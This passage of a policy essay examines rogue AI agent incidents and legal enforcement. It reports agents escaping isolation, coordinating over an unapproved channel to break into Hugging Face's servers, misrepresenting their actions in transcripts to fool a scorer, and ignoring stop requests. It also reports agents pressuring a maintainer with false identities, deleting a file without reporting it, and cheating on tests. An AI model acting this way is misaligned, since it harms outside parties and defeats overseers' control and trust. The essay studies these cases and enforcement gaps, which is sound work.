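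In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent exceeded its task and tried to conceal this. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. This evidence suggests that people can still detect such conduct but do not always monitor for it.

In July 2026, AISI staff ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

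| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The 21% rate is a poor estimate of how Mythos 5 would behave elsewhere. AISI gave the agents internet access, switched off the developers' safety filters, and did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. The runs also influenced one another, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents used. Most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort.

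The conduct went on from 25 to 28 July before general security monitoring raised an alert. AISI then stopped the runs within an hour. AISI could easily tell who was responsible because it was running the agents itself. A stranger who received one of the agents' messages would have had far more trouble.

Incident databases cover longer periods, but their counts differ widely. By early October, the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including unauthorised deletions, intrusions and interference with shutdown controls (Mawson, 2026, *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*). *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has 487 records for roughly the same years, but it also includes attacks that researchers only demonstrated. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has 3,607 unverified user reports and rates 79% of them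 as negligible or minor. The largest count is 120 times the smallest, so comparing the databases reveals little about whether violations are becoming more common.

The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, tests 20 models on the same 25 scenarios and gives the average share of runs in which each model's agent cheated. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. The scenarios are ordinary tasks, so they are more relevant to daily business than AISI's exercise, but they are still tests. Even the lowest rate would produce 8,000 cases of cheating in a million similar tasks.

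### Does a developer pay for breaking its own promise?

These figures all concern agents, but unpunished violations by developers could weaken enforcement in the same way. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken this law at least three times, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

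In May, OpenAI published a framework that commits it to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing tiers for any of them. OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" in its compliance. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the newer framework explained how its practices met particular regulatory requirements. OpenAI did assess GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the older framework, but the Midas Project objects that the older framework has no category for loss of control.

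The case is a useful test because detection and attribution are easy. Anyone can read the published documents, and nobody disputes who released the models. The open questions are whether OpenAI broke the rule and whether California will act. If the state investigates and accepts OpenAI's reading of the law, no violation has gone unpunished. If it drops the matter without explanation, other developers may conclude that they can ignore their own frameworks.

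In late September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation into incidents involving the company and its models. Bonta said that developers who fail to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks "can and should be held legally accountable". The subpoena is evidence that the state is willing to investigate OpenAI, but nothing in Mawson's description of it mentions the missing risk tiers or suggests that the state is pursuing the Midas Project's complaint. Less than three months have passed since the allegation, which is too soon to conclude from the lack of a reported penalty that the state has decided not to act.

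Even if a penalty were certain, it might not deter much. The maximum is $1 million per violation, or $3 million if each of the three releases counts as a separate violation. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $3 million in under three hours. An investigation and the bad publicity could cost the company more than the fine.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 lets developers choose their own rules and only requires them to follow those rules. Strictly enforcing a specific promise could therefore lead companies to make vaguer ones next time, unless customers or regulators demand detail.

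### Reasons to doubt that enforcement is eroding

Every legal system tolerates many violations. Police ignore most drivers who are slightly over the speed limit, yet the limit still slows traffic, partly because a driver at twice the limit expects to lose their licence. Unpunished violations are therefore a concern only if they become more frequent or more serious, or if enforcers would fail to act on a grave one, so simply counting them is not enough to show a problem. Drivers learn separately what they can get away with, whereas one training run can put the same habit into every copy of an AI model. But a developer who finds the habit can also retrain every copy.

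Better detection can also make a problem appear to grow. If agents commit 1,000 violations one year and investigators detect 10%, they report 100. If agents commit 800 the next year and investigators detect 30%, they report 240, and journalists will report that violations have more than doubled.

Measured rates of cheating can depend heavily on how well researchers detect it. The US standards agency NIST searched old test records and found cheating in 0.3% of those from one cybersecurity benchmark. It warned that its tool could have missed cases and that its figures count detections and are not a verdict on any model. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, individually audited 1,518 runs by 22 models and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs under ordinary instructions. The two studies used different models and denominators, so better detection may not explain the whole gap. Researchers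 can avoid missing cases by planting opportunities to cheat that a program can recognise with certainty, as Efroni does.

Conduct in tests may not match conduct in ordinary use. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of loss of control, and none had high external validity, meaning good grounds for expecting the same results outside the experiment. Those studies covered systems only up to mid-2025, but AISI's runs also lack high external validity, and AISI could not establish when its agents understood that their actions were real.

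Some evidence comes from real use, though it is of lower quality. METR believes that most of the 24 incidents it took from public documents happened in real use. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects user reports, including one of a coding agent that sent code to a live product against explicit instructions, and another of a system that was blocked from deleting files and found a different way to delete them. If even a few of these reports are accurate, such conduct also happens outside laboratories, but the reports can't establish how common it is. Tests could understate the problem, because an agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

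The most encouraging evidence is that one agent cheated in 0.8% of runs and another in 62.8%, which suggests that frequent cheating is not an unavoidable feature of capable agents. Rates vary even within one company, since Gray Swan recorded 8.0% for Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon. Instructions can also help. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest prompt lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more under some anti-cheating instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure.

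These gains may not carry over to agents that work together. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that buys the best-behaved model could therefore still see frequent cheating if its agents share a workspace with a supplier's less well-behaved agents.

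## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as evidence for both accounts

Agents have also drawn one another into misconduct that nobody staged. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of isolation during testing, communicated through an unapproved channel and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents communicated this way and about 700 took part in the attack, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

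The incident gives some support to both the sudden-break and gradual-erosion accounts. Hundreds of agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart organised an attack within days. But OpenAI staff had been seeing signs of trouble for about six weeks, and the work had continued.

### Six weeks of signals

OpenAI published its account on 26 August. The dates in this table come from OpenAI's technical report.

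| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages and instances of disallowed internet access | Training continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had compromised an internal service | Took the service offline and fixed the known flaws |
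| 7 July | | Resumed cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents entered Hugging Face's systems | Did not notice |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged suspicious activity | Investigated and began to stop the tests |
| 20 July | Investigators found evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Disclosed the incident publicly |

According to KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without naming OpenAI as the source. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

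The two companies established who was responsible by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had collected, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. They might therefore have traced the attack without OpenAI's help, but a less cooperative company could have slowed them down considerably.

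Until 19 July, people at OpenAI saw warning signs but did not connect them. The responders on 27 June knew that agents were exchanging messages, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the compromised service on 5 July did not know about the message channel or understand its importance. They dealt with a security flaw in one piece of software, and the tests restarted two days later.

A calculation illustrates what a company can lose this way. Suppose three teams each initially think a serious problem is 10% likely, and each would stop work if the probability rose above 50%. Each team sees a different warning sign, and each sign is four times as likely to appear if the problem is real. One sign raises the probability to 31%, so each team carries on, which is the right decision given what it has seen. A team that had seen any two of the signs would put the probability at 64% and stop.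 With all three signs, the probability would be 88%.

In June, OpenAI's responders needed a reason to stop a run. The company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a new procedure, under which responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### How quickly the agents coordinated

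The best evidence for a sudden break is how briefly OpenAI's repairs worked. The company spent 5 and 6 July fixing the service that agents had compromised and restarted its tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had internet access again and had set up a new way to exchange messages. They entered Hugging Face's systems three days later.

The main message channel carried about 70,000 messages in less than a week. Agents divided up the work, offered one another help and shared what they found. When one agent asked the others to wait while it prepared its next step, they did. Testing any one agent alone would have understated what they could do together, because an agent that was stuck could use another's discovery. Regulators who rely on single-agent tests could therefore misjudge the capability margin.

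The agents were not fully unified. OpenAI describes agents that got in one another's way and ignored requests to stop. Others read the messages, concluded that the plan was unethical and declined to join. A few took destructive action to prevent a transfer of private data. Two models were involved, but one, an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, did most of the damage. Copies of the same model, working on similar tasks, therefore made different choices.

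METR found that agents joined the attack steadily, not all at once. This counts against the most alarming version of correlated failure, in which every copy defects at the same moment. Someone watching would have had time to intervene after the first few joined. But the refusals did not protect Hugging Face. About 500 of the 1,200 agents stayed out of the attack, for whatever reason, and the other 700 were more than enough to carry it out.

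The incident was also not a break as defined earlier, because people regained control. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July and had halted all training and use of the research model by 25 July. It found one more version from the same model family still running and shut it down on 29 July. Restoring control took days, and the agents could not keep running once the company switched them off.

Stopping the agents might have taken longer if they had tried to stay. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they had also broken into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. In a separate test on 19 July, agents running on another model found and used access that earlier agents had left behind. If OpenAI had shut down only the agents it first caught, others could have continued where those agents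 stopped.

### Did oversight erode, or was it always weak?

Supporters of the erosion account can point out that OpenAI already had tools that might have caught the agents. It used automated monitors in many training runs and most internal coding work to read its models' "chain of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem. It did not run the monitors on these cybersecurity tests. OpenAI says the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

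That claim is probably somewhat optimistic. After studying the incident, OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, so it was partly testing them on an example they had been built to catch. The monitors in use in early July might have missed more. Even so, the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, so understanding what they intended did not require being cleverer than they were.

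Training may have made the problem worse while it went unaddressed. During one of the training runs that led to the research model, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment and shared information they were not supposed to. Some of this earned them rewards, and OpenAI thinks the reinforcement may have contributed to what they did in July. The research model was also in training during the weeks when agents could use the unapproved channel. As described earlier, unpunished cheating can strengthen a habit, but in that account the developer fails to detect the cheating, whereas here a team had seen some of it in May.

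This counts as erosion only if OpenAI's oversight had declined, and six weeks of missed signals at one company do not show that its staff would have responded better a year earlier. Perhaps OpenAI had always been slow to pass on warnings about its agents, and this had never mattered because earlier agents could not do much during the delay. In that case, the capability margin shrank because the agents improved while oversight stayed the same, and a regulator looking for deteriorating procedures would have found none.

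The decision of 27 June would be stronger evidence if anyone outside OpenAI had been able to examine how staff made it. METR and Redwood agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how effectively the company had investigated the incident and fixed its causes, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet. The evidence about the agents is unusually good, because METR took no payment and OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, but the evidence about the staff comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Outsiders have therefore checked the facts that support the break account much more thoroughly than those that support the erosion account.

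Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy organisation Encode AI, told Mission Local that it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, and acknowledges that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

### A test with its safeguards reduced

Both accounts have to be consistent with the fact that the agents were trying to pass a test, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

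Even so, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked and then deceive it, rather than to steal answers. Graber's mean field game is meant to explain this behaviour. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the effort was pointless.

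The incident does not look like Bostrom's treacherous turn. The agents did not spend months behaving well while they waited for an opportunity, and nothing in their reported reasoning suggests that they wanted power for its own sake. The incident therefore gives little support to accounts of sudden break that depend on agents patiently hiding their goals, and more to accounts that depend only on many agents breaking rules together.

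The agents also interfered with oversight, even though their goal was modest. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that about 7% of the transcripts they studied contained entries that misrepresented what the agent had done. The agents meant these entries to mislead the scorer, but the investigators were reading the same transcripts. As in METR's earlier collection of incidents, the investigators saw no agent successfully edit past entries, but their transcripts end on 13 July.

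The other reason for caution is that OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, which it could not do if they refused to hack. When it later gave a model the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold.

A reduction of that size could matter even more for a group of agents than for one. If each of 1,200 agents has an independent 1% chance of finding a way out and telling the rest, at least one will almost certainly succeed. If each agent's chance falls to 0.01%, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 11%, so a company that ran ten such tests would still expect about one escape. The actual chances are unknown, and the agents influenced one another, so the example only illustrates why a hundredfold improvement may leave a substantial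 risk.

The incident is also relevant to ordinary use, even though the safeguards were reduced. Laboratories have to run tests like this one on their newest models to find out what they can do. If the safeguards have to be removed for such tests, the test environment has to contain the models without them. OpenAI believed its environment could do this. AISI had a similar experience two weeks later, with agents whose filters it had switched off.

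### What to call it

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. It says that highly capable agents without proper safeguards can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. The condition about safeguards implies that people can still prevent such incidents, which OpenAI has both evidence and a commercial reason to believe. The incident meets the definition of a warning shot used here, since it was harmful and survivable and revealed a larger danger.

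Cotra also sees it as a warning shot, but fears it may be the last clear one. Writing in a personal capacity, she said it felt more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months before. In those cases, a single agent might edit a test so that its own work would pass. In July, hundreds of agents cooperated on projects that outlasted any one of them, and tried to hide what they had done.

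Her figure measures how agents are inclined to behave more than what they are able to do, and it is not a 50% probability of takeover. She thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company, from which she can imagine a path to takeover. But nobody knows how much change a takeover would require, so nobody can say what fraction of it has already happened. Her estimate also compares July with the earlier incidents that developers had published. If they had seen worse incidents and not disclosed them, the jump was smaller than it looks.

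Cotra's point about visibility is harder to dismiss. The agents made little effort to hide from people because they were focused on the scorer, and she believes they could easily have been more secretive if they had been concerned about human investigators. Later agents with the same abilities and that concern might leave much less evidence. For now, the July incident fits METR's earlier conclusion that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them very hard to shut down.

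Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines and obscures important issues. The article doesn't dismiss the incidents, and it describes growing concern among researchers. Its objection matters for attribution because "a rogue agent attacked Hugging Face" leaves out OpenAI's decision to restart its tests two days after finding that its agents had compromised an internal service.

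Even with a better word, the law would have to deal with the fact that people at OpenAI decided to run the test, reduce the safeguards and continue after the alerts, but that none of them decided to attack Hugging Face.

### Did OpenAI have to report the intrusion?

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in that office, said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of incident.

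| What counts as a critical safety incident | How the July intrusion compares |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, resulting in death or injury | No known death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | No known harm on that scale |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | No known death or injury |
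| A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

Only the deception category could plausibly apply. It covers conduct "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". That exclusion is narrower than Mission Local's summary, which describes the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, and nothing suggests that it designed the test to find out whether agents would deceive OpenAI. The attack's having begun during a test therefore does not by itself exclude it. The signals in May came from training runs, not from that test.

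OpenAI could still argue that its agents were deceiving an automated scorer, which is not obviously part of the company's "controls or monitoring". Its stronger argument is probably that stealing data from Hugging Face did not demonstrate a materially higher risk of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. But the definition of catastrophic risk includes incidents in which a model carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evades its developer's control, and the agents did both. They did not cause damage anywhere near that scale, so the question is how much a small incident reveals about the chance of a large one.

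Snow gave his view 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, which included evidence that agents had tampered with transcripts. His statement may not take those findings into account, although his office may have known more than the public did. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

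Even if the threshold had been lower, the 15-day deadline would have limited how much the state could do. OpenAI could have reported the signals of 26 May as late as 10 June, a month before the intrusion. But it could have waited until 12 July to report the alert of 27 June, and by then its agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. In October, after a separate incident involving Anthropic, a federal group called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents immediately (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*).

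A developer can violate SB 53 even if an incident falls below the reporting threshold. The law requires the largest developers to follow their published safety frameworks, which must describe how they manage the risk that a model will circumvent oversight during internal use. California could therefore ask whether OpenAI kept its commitments in June and July, even if it was not required to file a report.

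State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI's leaders had opposed that bill, but after the intrusion the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A company's support for a stricter law is easier to interpret once legislators have written one, because both a strict duty to report and a duty with many exceptions could be described as toughening.

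### The investigations

In August, the Iowa Attorney General and 14 colleagues asked OpenAI to preserve its records, protect any employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the tests that had led to the attack until it showed it could run them responsibly. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) then announced a subpoena on 24 August and accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight". California's attorney general, whose subpoena is mentioned above, opened his investigation in September and sought more detail about the security and risks of OpenAI's models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

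The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Curi reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC wanted documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The agency also planned to make executives testify. A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same day, but over its chatbot's safety for users, including children. Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's Department of Justice had also subpoenaed OpenAI by 2 November, a year after approving its restructuring as a for-profit company.

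These subpoenas are attempts to gather evidence and do not establish that OpenAI broke a law. It may be hard to find a law that fits. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without permission. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that such laws are poorly equipped to deal with agents. OpenAI had told its models to hack, but only within the test. A prosecutor would need to find someone who meant them to enter Hugging Face's servers, and there may be no such person.

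The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, argued at an event on 25 September that existing law already applies and that companies use human-sounding language about agents to avoid blame for results the companies caused. He said that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

His comparison works well for an agent that carries out an illegal instruction, but less well for the July attack, because nobody had told OpenAI's agents to do what they did. A closer comparison might be a company that keeps a dangerous animal behind a weak fence. The company did not want the animal to escape, but a court can still ask whether the fence was adequate and what the company did after finding the first hole.

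Consumer protection law avoids the problem of intent, but injury may be hard to prove. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Ferguson himself argued two years earlier, in a dissent in a case about an AI writing tool, that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that people could not avoid. The clearest victim in July was another company, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data. A deception case might be easier if the agency can find marketing that promised safeguards the company did not have.

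Investigators with subpoenas can also ask for material that METR and Redwood agreed not to pursue. Messages from late May and 27 June could show whether OpenAI's staff understood what the agents were doing and accepted the risk, or misread it as a routine fault. A court might judge the company more harshly if staff knowingly accepted the risk. The messages would also help to show whether the company had grown used to its agents' misconduct or had not yet learned to recognise it.

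## How slow erosion can end in a sudden collapse

By November, the July intrusion alone had drawn in federal, state and independent investigators. If agents caused hundreds of such incidents a year, enforcers could investigate only a few. Enforcement overload occurs when violations outnumber the cases enforcers can handle, so each violation is less likely to be punished. It connects the gradual and sudden accounts because a slowly growing workload can end in an abrupt loss of compliance.

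### Overload in the economics of crime

In *When Brute Force Fails*, Kleiman (2005) points out that the chance of punishment depends partly on how many other people are offending, although economists often treat it as something the authorities set. In his example, 1,000 commuters choose each day between paying $10 to park legally and risking a $30 ticket. One ticket-writer can write 100 tickets a day. If everyone parks illegally, each commuter has a 10% chance of a ticket, so parking illegally costs $3 on average, which is less than the $10 fee. If everyone else parks legally, a commuter who parks illegally is certain to get a $30 ticket, so paying the fee is cheaper.

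Either situation can sustain itself with the same commuters, fine and ticket-writer. The dividing line is 300 illegal parkers, where the expected fine is $10. With fewer, illegal parkers have a reason to stop, and with more, legal parkers have a reason to start parking illegally.

Kleiman shows in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) that enforcement can fail with only two potential offenders. Each would have to pay $10 to comply with a rule, the penalty for breaking it is $15, and the enforcer can punish only one person per round. If both break the rule, each expects to lose $7.50, which is less than the cost of complying, so both keep breaking it and the enforcer punishes someone every round. If the enforcer could punish both, both would comply and no one would be punished. The number of punishments is therefore a poor measure of whether a rule works.

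Like the companies described earlier, potential offenders have to estimate their chance of being punished. *Social Osmosis and Patterns of Crime* (Sah 1991) assumes that they rely largely on their own experience and that of acquaintances. In the model, past crime rates therefore influence present ones, and two groups in similar circumstances can have different rates. Compliance could thus stay low even after the ability to punish has recovered, because people still remember the years when nobody was punished.

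### An illustration with AI agents

This example uses hypothetical numbers. Enforcers can handle 100 cases a week, and every case they handle ends in a sanction. The probability that a violation is sanctioned is therefore the number of cases enforcers can handle divided by the number of violations, up to a maximum of 100%. Each agent has one chance a week to break a rule. Five per cent of agents always do, and the rest do so only if the sanction probability is below 40%. A principal who gains 4 from a violation and faces a penalty of 10 would have that threshold.

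| Agents | Share violating | Violations a week | Sanction probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 100% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 150 | 67% |
| 4,000 | 5% | 200 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 5% | 250 | 40% |
| Just over 5,000 | 100% | Just over 5,000 | 2% |

Once there are slightly more than 5,000 agents, the sanction probability falls below 40% and the other 95% start to violate too. The agents themselves have not changed, in capability or otherwise, and they have not conspired. Each responds only to its own chance of a sanction, so unlike the agents in a threshold cascade, they do not need to see one another defect.

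If the number of agents grew by 10% a month, nearly ten months would pass between the first fall in the sanction probability and the collapse. The violation rate would stay at 5% until the collapse, then jump to 100%, so a regulator who tracked only that rate would get no warning. The number of sanctions would be even less informative, because it would stay at 100 a week before, during and after the collapse.

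### Why undoing the cause may not be enough

In this example, 5,000 agents is a tipping point, the level of a slowly changing condition beyond which a system moves quickly to a different stable state. Removing the last few agents added would not reverse the collapse, because the remaining 5,000 would still be violating and each would face only a 2% chance of being sanctioned.

To raise that probability back to 40%, enforcers would need to handle 2,000 cases a week, 20 times as many as before. Otherwise, the population would have to shrink to 250 agents, or the penalty would have to rise from 10 to 200. This is hysteresis, where returning to an earlier state takes more than undoing the change that ended it.

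The factor of 20 arises because violations rise from 5% of agents to 100%. If only 1% always violated, the collapse would come later, at 25,000 agents, but restoring compliance would take 100 times the original capacity. A better-behaved population stays compliant under thin enforcement for longer, but if compliance fails, enforcers need a larger increase in capacity to restore it.

Enforcers need the extra capacity only until agents comply again. In Kleiman's car park, four ticket-writers can restore compliance and one can maintain it. He argues that a single ticket-writer could also restore it by concentrating on part of the car park first. Whether the collapse counts as a lapse of enforcement or only an outage depends on how readily people can find the extra capacity. It would be an outage if the regulator could run 20 times as many automated investigations within a week. If the regulator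 had to spend years recruiting and training inspectors, it would be a lapse, unless banks or cloud providers could block the violations directly.

Courts could have a tipping point even without a staff shortage. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) models the highest penalty that the law can enforce while human oversight of AI remains effective. One variable rises as cases become harder to prove or as more systems share the same underlying AI model. In the baseline calibration, legal doctrine has two stable states for almost all values of this variable between 1.66 and 3.05. As AI improves smoothly, the existing doctrine holds until the variable reaches 3.05, then fails at once. It recovers only if the variable falls back to about 1.66. These numbers come from the calibration, not from any real court, but the model shows that hysteresis does not depend on the particular assumptions of the overload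 example.

### How a small shock could start the collapse

A temporary shock can cause the collapse before the population reaches 5,000. If agents respond to the previous week's sanction probability, compliance fails once violations exceed 250 in a week. That takes just over 150 extra violations with 2,000 agents, but just over 50 with 4,000. A faulty update that made 60 more agents break the rule for a week would do no lasting damage in a population of 2,000, but would end compliance in a population of 4,000 even if engineers reversed the update the following week.

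Losing staff could have the same effect. With 2,000 agents, compliance would last until capacity fell below 40 cases a week. With 4,000, it would fail if capacity fell below 80, which could happen in a week when a quarter of the investigators were ill.

Coordinated violators could also create the shock deliberately. Kleiman acknowledges that all 1,000 commuters could overwhelm his ticket-writer by agreeing to park illegally on the same day, but he thinks this is unlikely without a meeting or conspiracy. AI agents may find it easier to coordinate, as the July attack suggests. Overload would make a joint defection more dangerous, because fewer agents would be needed for it to succeed.

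### When the decline stays smooth

The collapse in the example is abrupt partly because 95% of the agents have the same threshold. Kleiman notes that if offenders or opportunities differ, offending responds gradually to a change in punishment. But when enforcers' capacity is fixed, compliance can still collapse suddenly even if agents differ. If the thresholds of those 95% were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, compliance would collapse at just over 2,000 agents, much earlier than before. As soon as a sanction was less than certain, the agents with the highest thresholds would start to violate. This would lower the sanction probability further and lead agents with slightly lower thresholds to violate too, until the probability reached about 5%.

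The decline stays smooth if agents respond weakly enough that a 1% fall in the sanction probability raises violations by less than 1%, because each fall then causes a smaller further fall. Suppose the share of agents violating doubles each time the sanction probability drops to a quarter of its previous level. With 4,000 agents, 10% violate and the sanction probability is 25%. With 8,000 agents, 20% violate and the probability is about 6%. Enforcement still becomes very weak, but there is no tipping point, and returning to 2,000 agents restores the original level of compliance.

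Differences between people may also soften a collapse. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how people's capability changes as they delegate to AI. In some conditions, capability can end up high or low depending on where it started, much as compliance can in the overload example. But modeling everyone as identical overstates the loss, because in a varied population some people keep their skills while others lose them. Similarly, enforcement could collapse in one industry and survive in another that had kept its inspectors.

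Enforcers can also avoid a collapse if their capacity grows with the number of agents. In the original example, enforcers who could handle two cases a week for every 100 agents would keep the sanction probability at 40% however many agents there were. Kleiman says enforcement resources generally do not rise as quickly as offences. AI monitors could change this, since running another copy of a monitor costs much less than hiring an inspector.

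Human capacity is harder to expand. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that people struggle to oversee agents that act at superhuman speed and scale, and that the cost of oversight can undermine the autonomy that makes agents worth using. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the volume of agents' activity also tires overseers and leads them to trust automation too much. If so, capacity could shrink as the workload grows, and the collapse would come earlier than in the example. At the software company that doubled its output, review capacity stayed nearly fixed, as the example assumes, since the typical reviewer commented on no more pull requests as the volume grew.

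### How well the assumptions fit real offenders

Overload causes a collapse only if compliance depends strongly on the chance of punishment. Durlauf and Nagin find very substantial evidence that punishment deters crime when it is certain, and cite studies in which crime is lower where there are more police. Tyler (2024) agrees that deterrence can work but reports that its measured effects are typically weak. He cites a study of drug laws in which differences in people's estimates of the risk explained only about 5% of the variation in drug use.

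A collapse would do less damage if fewer agents responded to the risk of sanctions. Suppose 5% of agents always break the rules, 10% break them only when the sanction probability is below 40%, and 85% always comply. Just above 5,000 agents, the share breaking the rules would jump from 5% to 15%, and the sanction probability would fall to about 13%. Restoring compliance would take three times the original enforcement capacity instead of 20 times. Developers could therefore make a collapse less severe by training agents to obey rules regardless of the risk of sanctions. Studies of human offenders cannot establish how many agents would obey regardless of that risk, and companies that calculate expected costs may respond to sanctions more sharply than drug users.

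For a sudden collapse, the probability of a sanction also has to fall as violations rise. Bar-Gill and Harel (2001), in *Crime Rates and Expected Sanctions*, conclude that a rising crime rate can raise or lower the expected sanction, by varying amounts. For example, a wave of violations might overwhelm an agency, or it might persuade a legislature to double the agency's budget. The outcome would then depend on whether the legislature acted before compliance failed.

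Some rules are probably more vulnerable to collapse than others. *Crime and Social Interactions* (Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman, 1995) estimates how much people's decisions to offend depend on one another. The effect is largest for petty crimes such as car theft, moderate for assault and robbery, and almost negligible for murder. Overloaded enforcement may be one reason for this dependence, but people also imitate one another. If agents follow the same pattern, overload is more likely to end compliance with rules on record-keeping than with rules against attacks on hospitals. Enforcers can also handle the gravest violations first, which protects the rules against them but leaves other rules less protected.

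### Where the sudden part comes in

Kasirzadeh, Cotra and the research group EleutherAI each describe how slow changes could lead to a loss of control, but they disagree about where any sudden change would occur.

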